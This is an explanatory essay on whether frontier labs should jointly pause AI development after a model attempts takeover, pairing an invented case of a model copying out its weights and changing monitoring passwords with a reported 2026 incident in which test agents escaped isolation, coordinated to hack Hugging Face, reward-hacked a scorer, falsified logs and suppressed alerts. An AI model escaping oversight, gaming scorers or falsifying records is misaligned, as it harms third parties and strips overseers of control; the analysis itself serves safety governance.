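# An industry-wide pause in AI development after one company's model attempts a takeover

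## What an industry-wide pause after one incident would mean

In an industry-wide pause in AI development, all or nearly all frontier laboratories (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) would stop a stated set of activities, either for a stated time or until stated conditions are met. No such pause has happened, though proposals to pause or slow AI go back to at least 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they made little sense then, because models could not act coherently in the world and researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. He now favours slowing down, though not stopping, partly because of the attack of July 2026, in which agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. An agent is a model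 connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can work through a long task with little supervision.

That attack fell short of a bid for power. But suppose one laboratory's model did make such a bid, and either the laboratory caught it or the bid failed. The laboratory would have strong reason to switch the model off. Its competitors would be in a stranger position, because they would be asked to stop work over another company's failure when their own models had done nothing comparable.

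### What counts as a takeover attempt

A takeover attempt occurs when an AI model, without anyone asking it to, tries to gain lasting control of computers, money or institutions against the will of the people responsible for the model. Researchers more often write about "loss of control", a broader term whose meaning they do not agree on. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), it usually refers to takeover by capable systems whose goals diverge from those of their developers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a passive form, in which people hand decisions to AI until they can no longer oversee them, from an active form, in which systems work around or against oversight. A takeover attempt is an example of the active form.

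The following case is invented. Laboratory A, in the United States, uses its newest model internally to write software. Over one weekend, the model copies its own parameters (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) to rented servers outside the company. It opens accounts to pay for the servers and changes the passwords on the system A uses to monitor it. Nobody told it to do any of this. An engineer notices the outgoing traffic, A cuts the connection and wipes the servers, and nobody is hurt.

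Laboratories B and C are also American and train their models in much the same way as A. B is halfway through training its next model, and C is two weeks from releasing one. Laboratory D, a third American competitor, says that its methods differ and that the incident does not affect it. Laboratory E is in China and releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A single different fact would change how A's weekend incident is classified. If a thief with a stolen password had told the model to copy itself out, the incident would be misuse, because the aim would be a person's. The remedy would then lie more in access controls and criminal law than in how A trains models. If an engineer had asked for a backup and the model had sent it to the wrong place by mistake, the incident would be an accident.

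Breaking rules to score well on a test is harder to separate from an attempted takeover. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The July attack looks closer to this than to a takeover, since by Amodei's account the agents tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. But a model that seized a data centre to make sure it passed a test would be doing both. Control over computers and money helps with almost any goal, including a high score, which is why theorists expect sufficiently goal-directed systems to acquire resources and resist interference whatever their final goal. The definition therefore depends on whether the model tried to gain lasting control, for any purpose.

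Motive still matters for predicting what the model, or a similar one, will do next. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes five motives: curiosity that takes a model beyond its authorised scope, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and approval-seeking at the expense of truth. Any of the first three might have led A's model to copy itself out, and the server logs could look the same in each case.

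The fact that A stopped the attempt does not settle much either. Under the definition in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an operator loses control of an agent only if the agent takes an unauthorised action, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. A's model met those conditions when its parameters reached the rented servers. If a firewall had blocked the transfer, the same behaviour would not have counted as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by the damage they do and the difficulty of containing them, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. A's incident would probably rank as a deviation, the mildest grade. These criteria suit an insurer or a court, but the case for a pause rests on what the attempt reveals about the next one. An incident that reveals a grave danger without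 causing a catastrophe is commonly called a warning shot.

Views on how soon a takeover attempt might happen changed during 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts using evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly misaligned as the one in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. This was one executive's forecast, but he had seen a summer of incidents that occurred after the report's evidence cutoff.

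### The stages that a pause could stop

A pause could apply to any stage of building and using a model. In pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, a new model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as a sum or working code. After that, the company may use the model internally, including for research on its successor. The last stage is public release, either through the company's own servers, which it can switch off, or as open weights, which it cannot recall.

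Pausing only one stage of AI development would let the others continue. Company A's model misbehaved during internal use, before any customer had access to it, so a ban on public releases would not have prevented the incident. A halt to pretraining would not freeze capabilities either. The same report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training and from using more computing power when the model runs.

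The two pauses Anthropic adopted in November 2026 fell far short of a halt in AI development. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it, though work on safety and security may continue during that time.

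### Four responses

A's smallest possible response is to withdraw the model. OpenAI did this after the July attack by deactivating and encrypting a research prototype that had taken part and cutting off its researchers' access to it. But withdrawal doesn't change how A trains its models, so if that training produced the tendency to attempt a takeover, A's next model may well have it too.

A could go further and pause as a company. OpenAI did so in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that this came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI takes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Anthropic's six-week delay was also a pause by one company, although Amodei says that no incident prompted it. Outsiders have to take much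 of this on trust. The newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. Its writer still believes that something moved, because a false statement in Anthropic's share prospectus would carry legal risk.

For a pause to be industry-wide, B, C and D would have to stop the same activities as A. If E carries on, whether the pause still counts as industry-wide depends on how close E is to the frontier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a pause of a few weeks could leave E out and still cover the most capable models, but a year-long pause could not, because E would have time to catch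 up.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, and it is easy to mistake for a pause. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, which Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported as a break with years of feuding. But in the plan he published that day, Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, only that companies take adequate time to make models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Amodei (2026) went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A laboratory that has agreed to pacing has therefore not promised to stop when a competitor's model attempts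 a takeover.

### Pausing after an event and pausing after a test

The trigger for a pause under an agreement or law is the finding or event that starts it. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the trigger is a model failing an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They analyse the capability, put precautions in place and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions of differing strength: voluntary pausing under public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor whose verdict binds all its clients, and a legal duty. The companies' own proposals of November 2026 also rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold, and Amodei would block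 the training or deployment of models that reach such thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

A capability test can be run before any harm occurs, and the parties can write down the pass mark in advance. But it measures only what a model can do, and *SysAdmin* (2026) notes that loss of control also requires a propensity to use that ability to take control. A takeover attempt is evidence of both. Experiments struggle to provide this kind of evidence. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025, and found none that gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They called the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the outcome. They add that responsible research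 may never produce stronger evidence about the most dangerous properties, because realistic test conditions would themselves be dangerous.

An incident is still an awkward trigger for a pause. It happens at an unplanned time, after at least one safeguard has failed, and the company that holds the logs has the most to lose from a harsh verdict. The most serious attempts may also go undetected, so an agreement that relied only on incidents would depend on the first attempt being clumsy enough to catch.

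Either way, B and C would find it hardest to accept that they must stop because of something learned about another company's model.

### Why the others might stop, and why they might not

B's and C's models may share the flaw, because frontier laboratories use similar architectures and similar sequences of pretraining and reinforcement learning. If something in those shared methods produced the behaviour of A's model, the incident is evidence about B's and C's models that their own tests may have missed. This reasoning underlies Amodei's view that every frontier company should act as if the July attack had happened to it.

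The record of 2026 gives him some support. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists intrusions into other organisations' systems by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September. It is hard to blame incidents at four companies on carelessness at one. But Google's and Meta's cases arose in tests of hacking ability, Anthropic found its own while reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let its model reach the internet. The companies may share a habit of isolating their tests poorly, in which case the testing should stop, at least until the isolation is reliable. Also, none of these cases amounts to a takeover attempt.

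The other reason is that if A stops alone, it may only hand the lead to B. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10%, and that even this is optimistic, since staff and computing power would move to its rivals. The post also predicts that the company that stopped would lose its influence over policy. These are one writer's estimates, but American laboratories are only months apart, so A could lose its lead by pausing for half a year.

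Taken alone, this second argument is weaker than it seems. If only A's methods were dangerous, A falling behind would be good for everyone else. Losing the lead to B makes the world less safe only if B is about as likely as A to lose control of a model, either because it shares A's flaw or because it has dangerous faults of its own. The argument about the race therefore depends on a judgement about B's models, and an incident at A provides only part of the evidence needed to make it.

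The simplest objection to a general pause is that A may just have been careless. Amodei himself writes in his November essay that whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. If A rushed its training and left its monitoring system open to the model it was supposed to watch, B may need only to check its own security. A general halt would then set back the careful companies as much as the careless one, and remove part of the reward for being careful.

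Amodei does not draw that conclusion. In September he called it a mistake to dismiss the July attack as the failure of one company. The two positions are compatible if safety depends on care and no company is yet careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who wants stronger measures, grants in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks that even the standard Anthropic presents as the highest is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, C gains little by showing that it is more careful than A.

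D is making the careless-company argument, and it may be right, since a laboratory that really does train differently could have avoided the flaw. But D benefits if the others believe it, and D holds the records that would show whether it is telling the truth.

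## What the laboratories stopped after the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In the second half of 2026, the real laboratories faced a milder version of the choice that B, C and D face in the invented case. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI held nearly all the evidence, and its competitors had to decide whether the failure gave them reason to doubt their own models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and three outside investigators published their findings.

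### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into software with a known weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards on its public products, and relied on isolated virtual computers to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype carried out the attack, with the prototype responsible for most of it.

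During training runs in May, two months before the attack, agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed, but the company's incident leaders did not understand what was happening. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' traffic overwhelmed the store on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. This first halt lasted about two days. OpenAI repaired the store and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before its incident leaders understood that agents were using the store to exchange messages.

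The agents built a new board on 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.) By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents, the vast majority of those then using the board, were attacking Hugging Face. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

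Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July set off a wider investigation. The next day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. If an agreement had started a pause when a developer found an incident, the other laboratories would have kept working for at least eight days after the break-in began.

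### Why the agents did it

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness in the software can't be used to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the attack, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

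Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, which gained the agents nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flag.

Some agents attacked Hugging Face despite noting, in the reasoning that models write out as they work, that doing so was probably unauthorised. One stopped because of this concern, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. The investigators also found agents researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale.

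These findings come from three investigators who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received so many long transcripts, about 1,300, that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, although the investigators state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that some drafting decisions were affected by their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

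### Whether it was a takeover attempt

The attack meets most of the definition. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they took control of computers there and at OpenAI against the will of both companies. It is unclear whether they tried to make that control last.

Some agents appear to have sought access they could use later. In June an agent created a permanent account for itself on OpenAI's software store. In July another gained a foothold on a cloud platform from which to launch later attacks. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped their own tasks to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

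But the agents' control was tied to the test. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Redwood Research described what it had seen as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. An agent seeking a score could still attempt a takeover, but it is less likely to keep control, because it has little use for a server once its test is over. Company A's model, by contrast, had arranged to keep paying for its servers.

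On balance, the attack falls just short of a takeover attempt. That judgement could change, because the outside investigators looked only at events up to 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of the following week, when the agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. The events of that week bear most directly on whether the agents were trying to keep control.

The attack was a warning shot whether or not it counts as an attempted takeover, and OpenAI itself uses that phrase. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

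### Similar incidents at other companies

The break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed over the next two months were apparently less severe. Anthropic was the first to disclose, reporting intrusions into three organisations on 30 July. Its models, like OpenAI's, had been running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) traces one case to a test environment run by an outside firm. In another, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 kept its initial belief that it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

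Meta followed on 5 August, disclosing that its Muse model had hacked another company during testing by Irregular, a security start-up. Google's case became public on 18 September, although it had happened in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If an industry-wide pause had depended on companies reporting their own incidents, Google's case would not have triggered one until four months after it happened.

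OpenAI's later searches found unauthorised activity by its agents beyond the original attack. By late October it had told over 100 organisations about such activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Responsibility for other cases remains unclear. The research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website and found that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

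### OpenAI's pauses

As soon as it discovered the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on some kinds of jobs, including those where the models could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened the environments where it trains and tests them. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which covered the announcement on 18 August. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

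The attack was one reason for the pause. Another, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, was preliminary evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down in August even if its agents had never left their test environment, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the attack caused. The pause in training did not prevent a release. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), six days after the large run restarted.

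The repairs failed in September, when a research model whose training was supposed to be cut off from the internet used a configuration error to get online and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI described this as the first security incident of its kind since July, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This time the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It kept some agents running to try to break out of the strengthened environments, and they found several ways out. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut frontier training off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

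OpenAI described the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training. A competitor that had paused alongside OpenAI and relied on that announcement would have stayed idle for those three weeks. In a real industry-wide pause, participants would need to know at once when one of them restarted.

While training was paused, OpenAI also decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, it made the decision on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was still holding the model back on 18 November, although it had resumed training frontier models by then. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published that day, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as its example of a model that the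 company holds back when it needs more time.

### Anthropic's pauses

At the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. In its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Nolan links the pause to Anthropic's own incidents, including the one with Mythos 5.

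Axios also reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave its pretraining researchers security work and had product teams stop developing new features. Nolan dates the start of the engineers' move to April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the changes were not purely a response to the summer's incidents.

Anthropic's next measures, which Amodei announced on 30 November, had even less to do with any incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to give Anthropic time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

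Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the decision to safeguards against misuse that were not yet strong enough. That concern is about what customers might do with a model, not about a model acting on its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had still released models in recent months, including updates to its strongest lines, Mythos and Fable.

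The effect of losing six weeks depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing. A few weeks before Amodei's announcement, METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. If that is right, Anthropic could lose six weeks and still advance further in a year than it used to.

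### The record compared

Nolan, writing on 2 September, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause in training, which implies that Google, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok, had announced none in the six weeks since OpenAI's disclosure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did say in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

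| Company | What stopped | When and for how long | Stated reason | What continued or came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The July attack; Astra's possible hacking ability | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Need for more evidence of alignment and working safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
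| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal running of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Agents testing OpenAI's defences |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; still held back on 18 November | Unauthorised behaviour | Frontier training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models; external hacking tests | Several weeks, announced at the end of August | Its own models' unauthorised actions | Updates to Mythos and Fable in the autumn |
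| Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | November to January, at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety; no incident | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced 30 November | Safeguards too weak against misuse | Existing models |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Disclosed in mid-September | Safety and security concerns | No training pause announced by 2 September |
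| Google | No training pause announced by 2 September | – | – | Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September |
| xAI | No training pause announced by 2 September | – | – | – |

The laboratories paused separately and only in part, with no common start, scope or end. OpenAI restarted its largest run a few days before Anthropic revealed any pause of its own. Google announced Gemini 4 on the last full day of OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI mostly stopped reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's longest delay was to pretraining, and there is no record that even these two companies ever agreed to stop the same kind of work.

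Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited another company's incident as its reason for stopping, but OpenAI's may have led indirectly to Anthropic's pause. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching past test runs, and disclosed them nine days after OpenAI went public. OpenAI's news may have prompted that search, but the timing is only weak evidence of this, and some in the industry credited both companies' August pauses to an open letter from AI employees.

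The July attack fell short of a takeover attempt, and the companies could treat much of it as a failure of test security, so a real attempt might bring a stronger response. The measures missing in 2026 would also matter more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the August pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

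## Deciding whether an incident should stop other companies

In 2026 each company judged for itself what a competitor's incident meant for its own models. For an industry-wide pause, they would have to agree on this within days. In the invented case, company A's competitors need to know whether A's model acted without instruction, whether it was trying to gain control or had a narrower goal, whether it would do it again, and whether the cause was a training method or tool that they also use.

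### What the evidence can show

The quickest question to settle is whether anyone told the model to copy itself out. A's staff can read the instructions the model received, check who had logged in, and look through the web pages and files it read while working, since an outsider can hide commands in a web page and a model may follow them as if its user had written them. These checks might take a day or two if A could trust its logs. But A's model had changed the passwords on the monitoring system, and real agents have interfered with monitoring too. California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) says the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A would therefore want records that its model could not reach,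 such as the bills from the company that rented out the servers.

It is harder to tell whether the model was after control or a narrower goal. Its written reasoning is a clue, but can be misleading. Its actions after control stopped helping with its task are better evidence. If it finished the software on Saturday and rented more servers on Sunday, it didn't rent them to finish the software. A can also replay the weekend in an isolated copy of its network, changing one thing at a time. If the model stops copying itself when its score no longer depends on finishing the job, it was probably after the score. The incident would still count as a takeover attempt, but B would know which of its own training tasks to examine. These replays could take days or weeks, since A has to make the copy convincing enough that the model does not treat it as a test.

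Replays also give some idea of how often the model would try again. One repeat proves that the weekend was no fluke, but it takes many clean replays to show that repeats are rare. If A replays the weekend 100 times and the model behaves every time, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, A would need about 30,000 clean replays, which would take two months if it ran 1,000 two-day replays at a time.

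To find the cause, A can test earlier saved versions of the model, as well as models that started from the same pretraining but went through different later steps. If the behaviour appears only after one stage of reinforcement learning, B needs to know whether it uses the same stage. B can also run A's scenario on its own model within days of receiving it, without needing A's model. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Doing the same after an incident would make B's results more believable. If B's model also copies itself out, a shared cause becomes very likely. A negative result would tell B less, because A built the scenario around its own tools. Retraining a model without the suspect step would be the most convincing test, but it could take months.

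The cause could also be a tool that several companies share. Companies buy training tasks and testing services from outside firms, and in 2026 both Anthropic and Meta had a break-in during tests that an outside firm ran. A faulty product could affect all of its buyers and no other companies. Those buyers could stop using it and continue the rest of their training.

An incident can also have two causes, one that made the model try and another that let it succeed. People arguing about the July attack have not separated the two. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according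 to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both could be right, because the flawed environment explains how the agents got out, while their training may explain why they tried. A competitor with better test environments could dismiss the flawed environment but not the training.

### How the other laboratories would find out

B can't examine any of this until it learns of the incident, and the main laws on AI incidents require developers to tell governments, not one another.

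| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act | In force |
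| US FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

A might not have to report the weekend's incident to California. The state's law, in CounselStack's copy, covers the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was. A would have to report the incident only if the model's changing the monitoring passwords counted as using "deceptive techniques" to subvert A's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A's lawyers could argue that either way. The European code fits the case better, because its five-day deadline expressly covers a model that copies out its own parameters.

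The federal bill would also apply to what happened at A that weekend. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it did harm. The bill would replace the reporting rules in California and New York. But it would give officials no power to demand documents, so they would depend on what A chose to tell them.

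Even a prompt report might never reach B. The reporting rules in CounselStack's copy of the California law exempt these reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the rules do not mention competitors. The state will publish only anonymised, combined information, and the first such report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Such a report might help B improve its safety practices, but not decide whether to stop this week.

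Some proposed reporting rules might not cover A's incident, because its model had not reached customers. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), for example, draws on nuclear power and aviation to design a mandatory system for models already in deployment. Australia is considering broader rules after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website in June, which the prime minister made public only in September. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the disclosure inadequate and plans to require rapid notification. An official review also recommended time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and protections for people who report near misses. The government has not yet drafted the law.

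Companies could tell one another about an incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement's scope as narrow, covering risks to national security and public safety. A takeover attempt seems to qualify, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that laboratories worry about antitrust scrutiny when they work together.

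The Paris call of November 2026 goes further in its written commitments. Its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

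### Who should judge

A knows most about the incident and has the strongest motive to play it down, since an honest account could drive away customers and supply evidence for a lawsuit. Once the facts are public, A may instead want to show that other companies share the cause, because that would spread the blame and stop its competitors too. OpenAI has an interest in showing that every laboratory has the problem, and California has an interest in showing that OpenAI was at fault. Either could be right, but neither should make the final decision.

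Competitors have mixed motives too. D gains most if everyone thinks the incident was serious but only A was to blame, because then A must stop and D can continue. A company that has fallen behind might exaggerate both the danger and the likelihood that other companies' models share the problem, since a general pause would hold back the leaders while it caught up. It might even report a minor incident of its own to help bring about a pause. The most credible statements are those that go against the speaker's interests. For example, if B announces that its current model did the same thing while it is halfway through training the next one, the others have good reason to believe it.

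Outside investigators have less at stake, but they need more access than the six days OpenAI allowed after the July attack. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will see training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions to judge whether models could covertly work against their developers. Investigators who already know a company's systems could work faster after an incident. But to find a common cause they must compare A's training with B's, which would require access to both companies and permission to use what they learned at one to judge the other. The six companies in the White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026),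 but each could hire a different one, and an auditor working for only one company could not make this comparison alone.

A government institute could make that comparison without revealing one company's secrets to another. It would need legal powers to obtain evidence and protection from political interference. *Congress moves at tech pace* cites the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents and can compel evidence. The US government also created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, which investigated a major intrusion at Microsoft, but it could not compel evidence and had no basis in statute. The government dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation. An AI institute set up the same way could be dissolved just as it received A's case. The commentary also attributes aviation's safety record partly to a promise that people who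 promptly report near misses will usually escape discipline. A similar promise would give A less reason to hide what happened.

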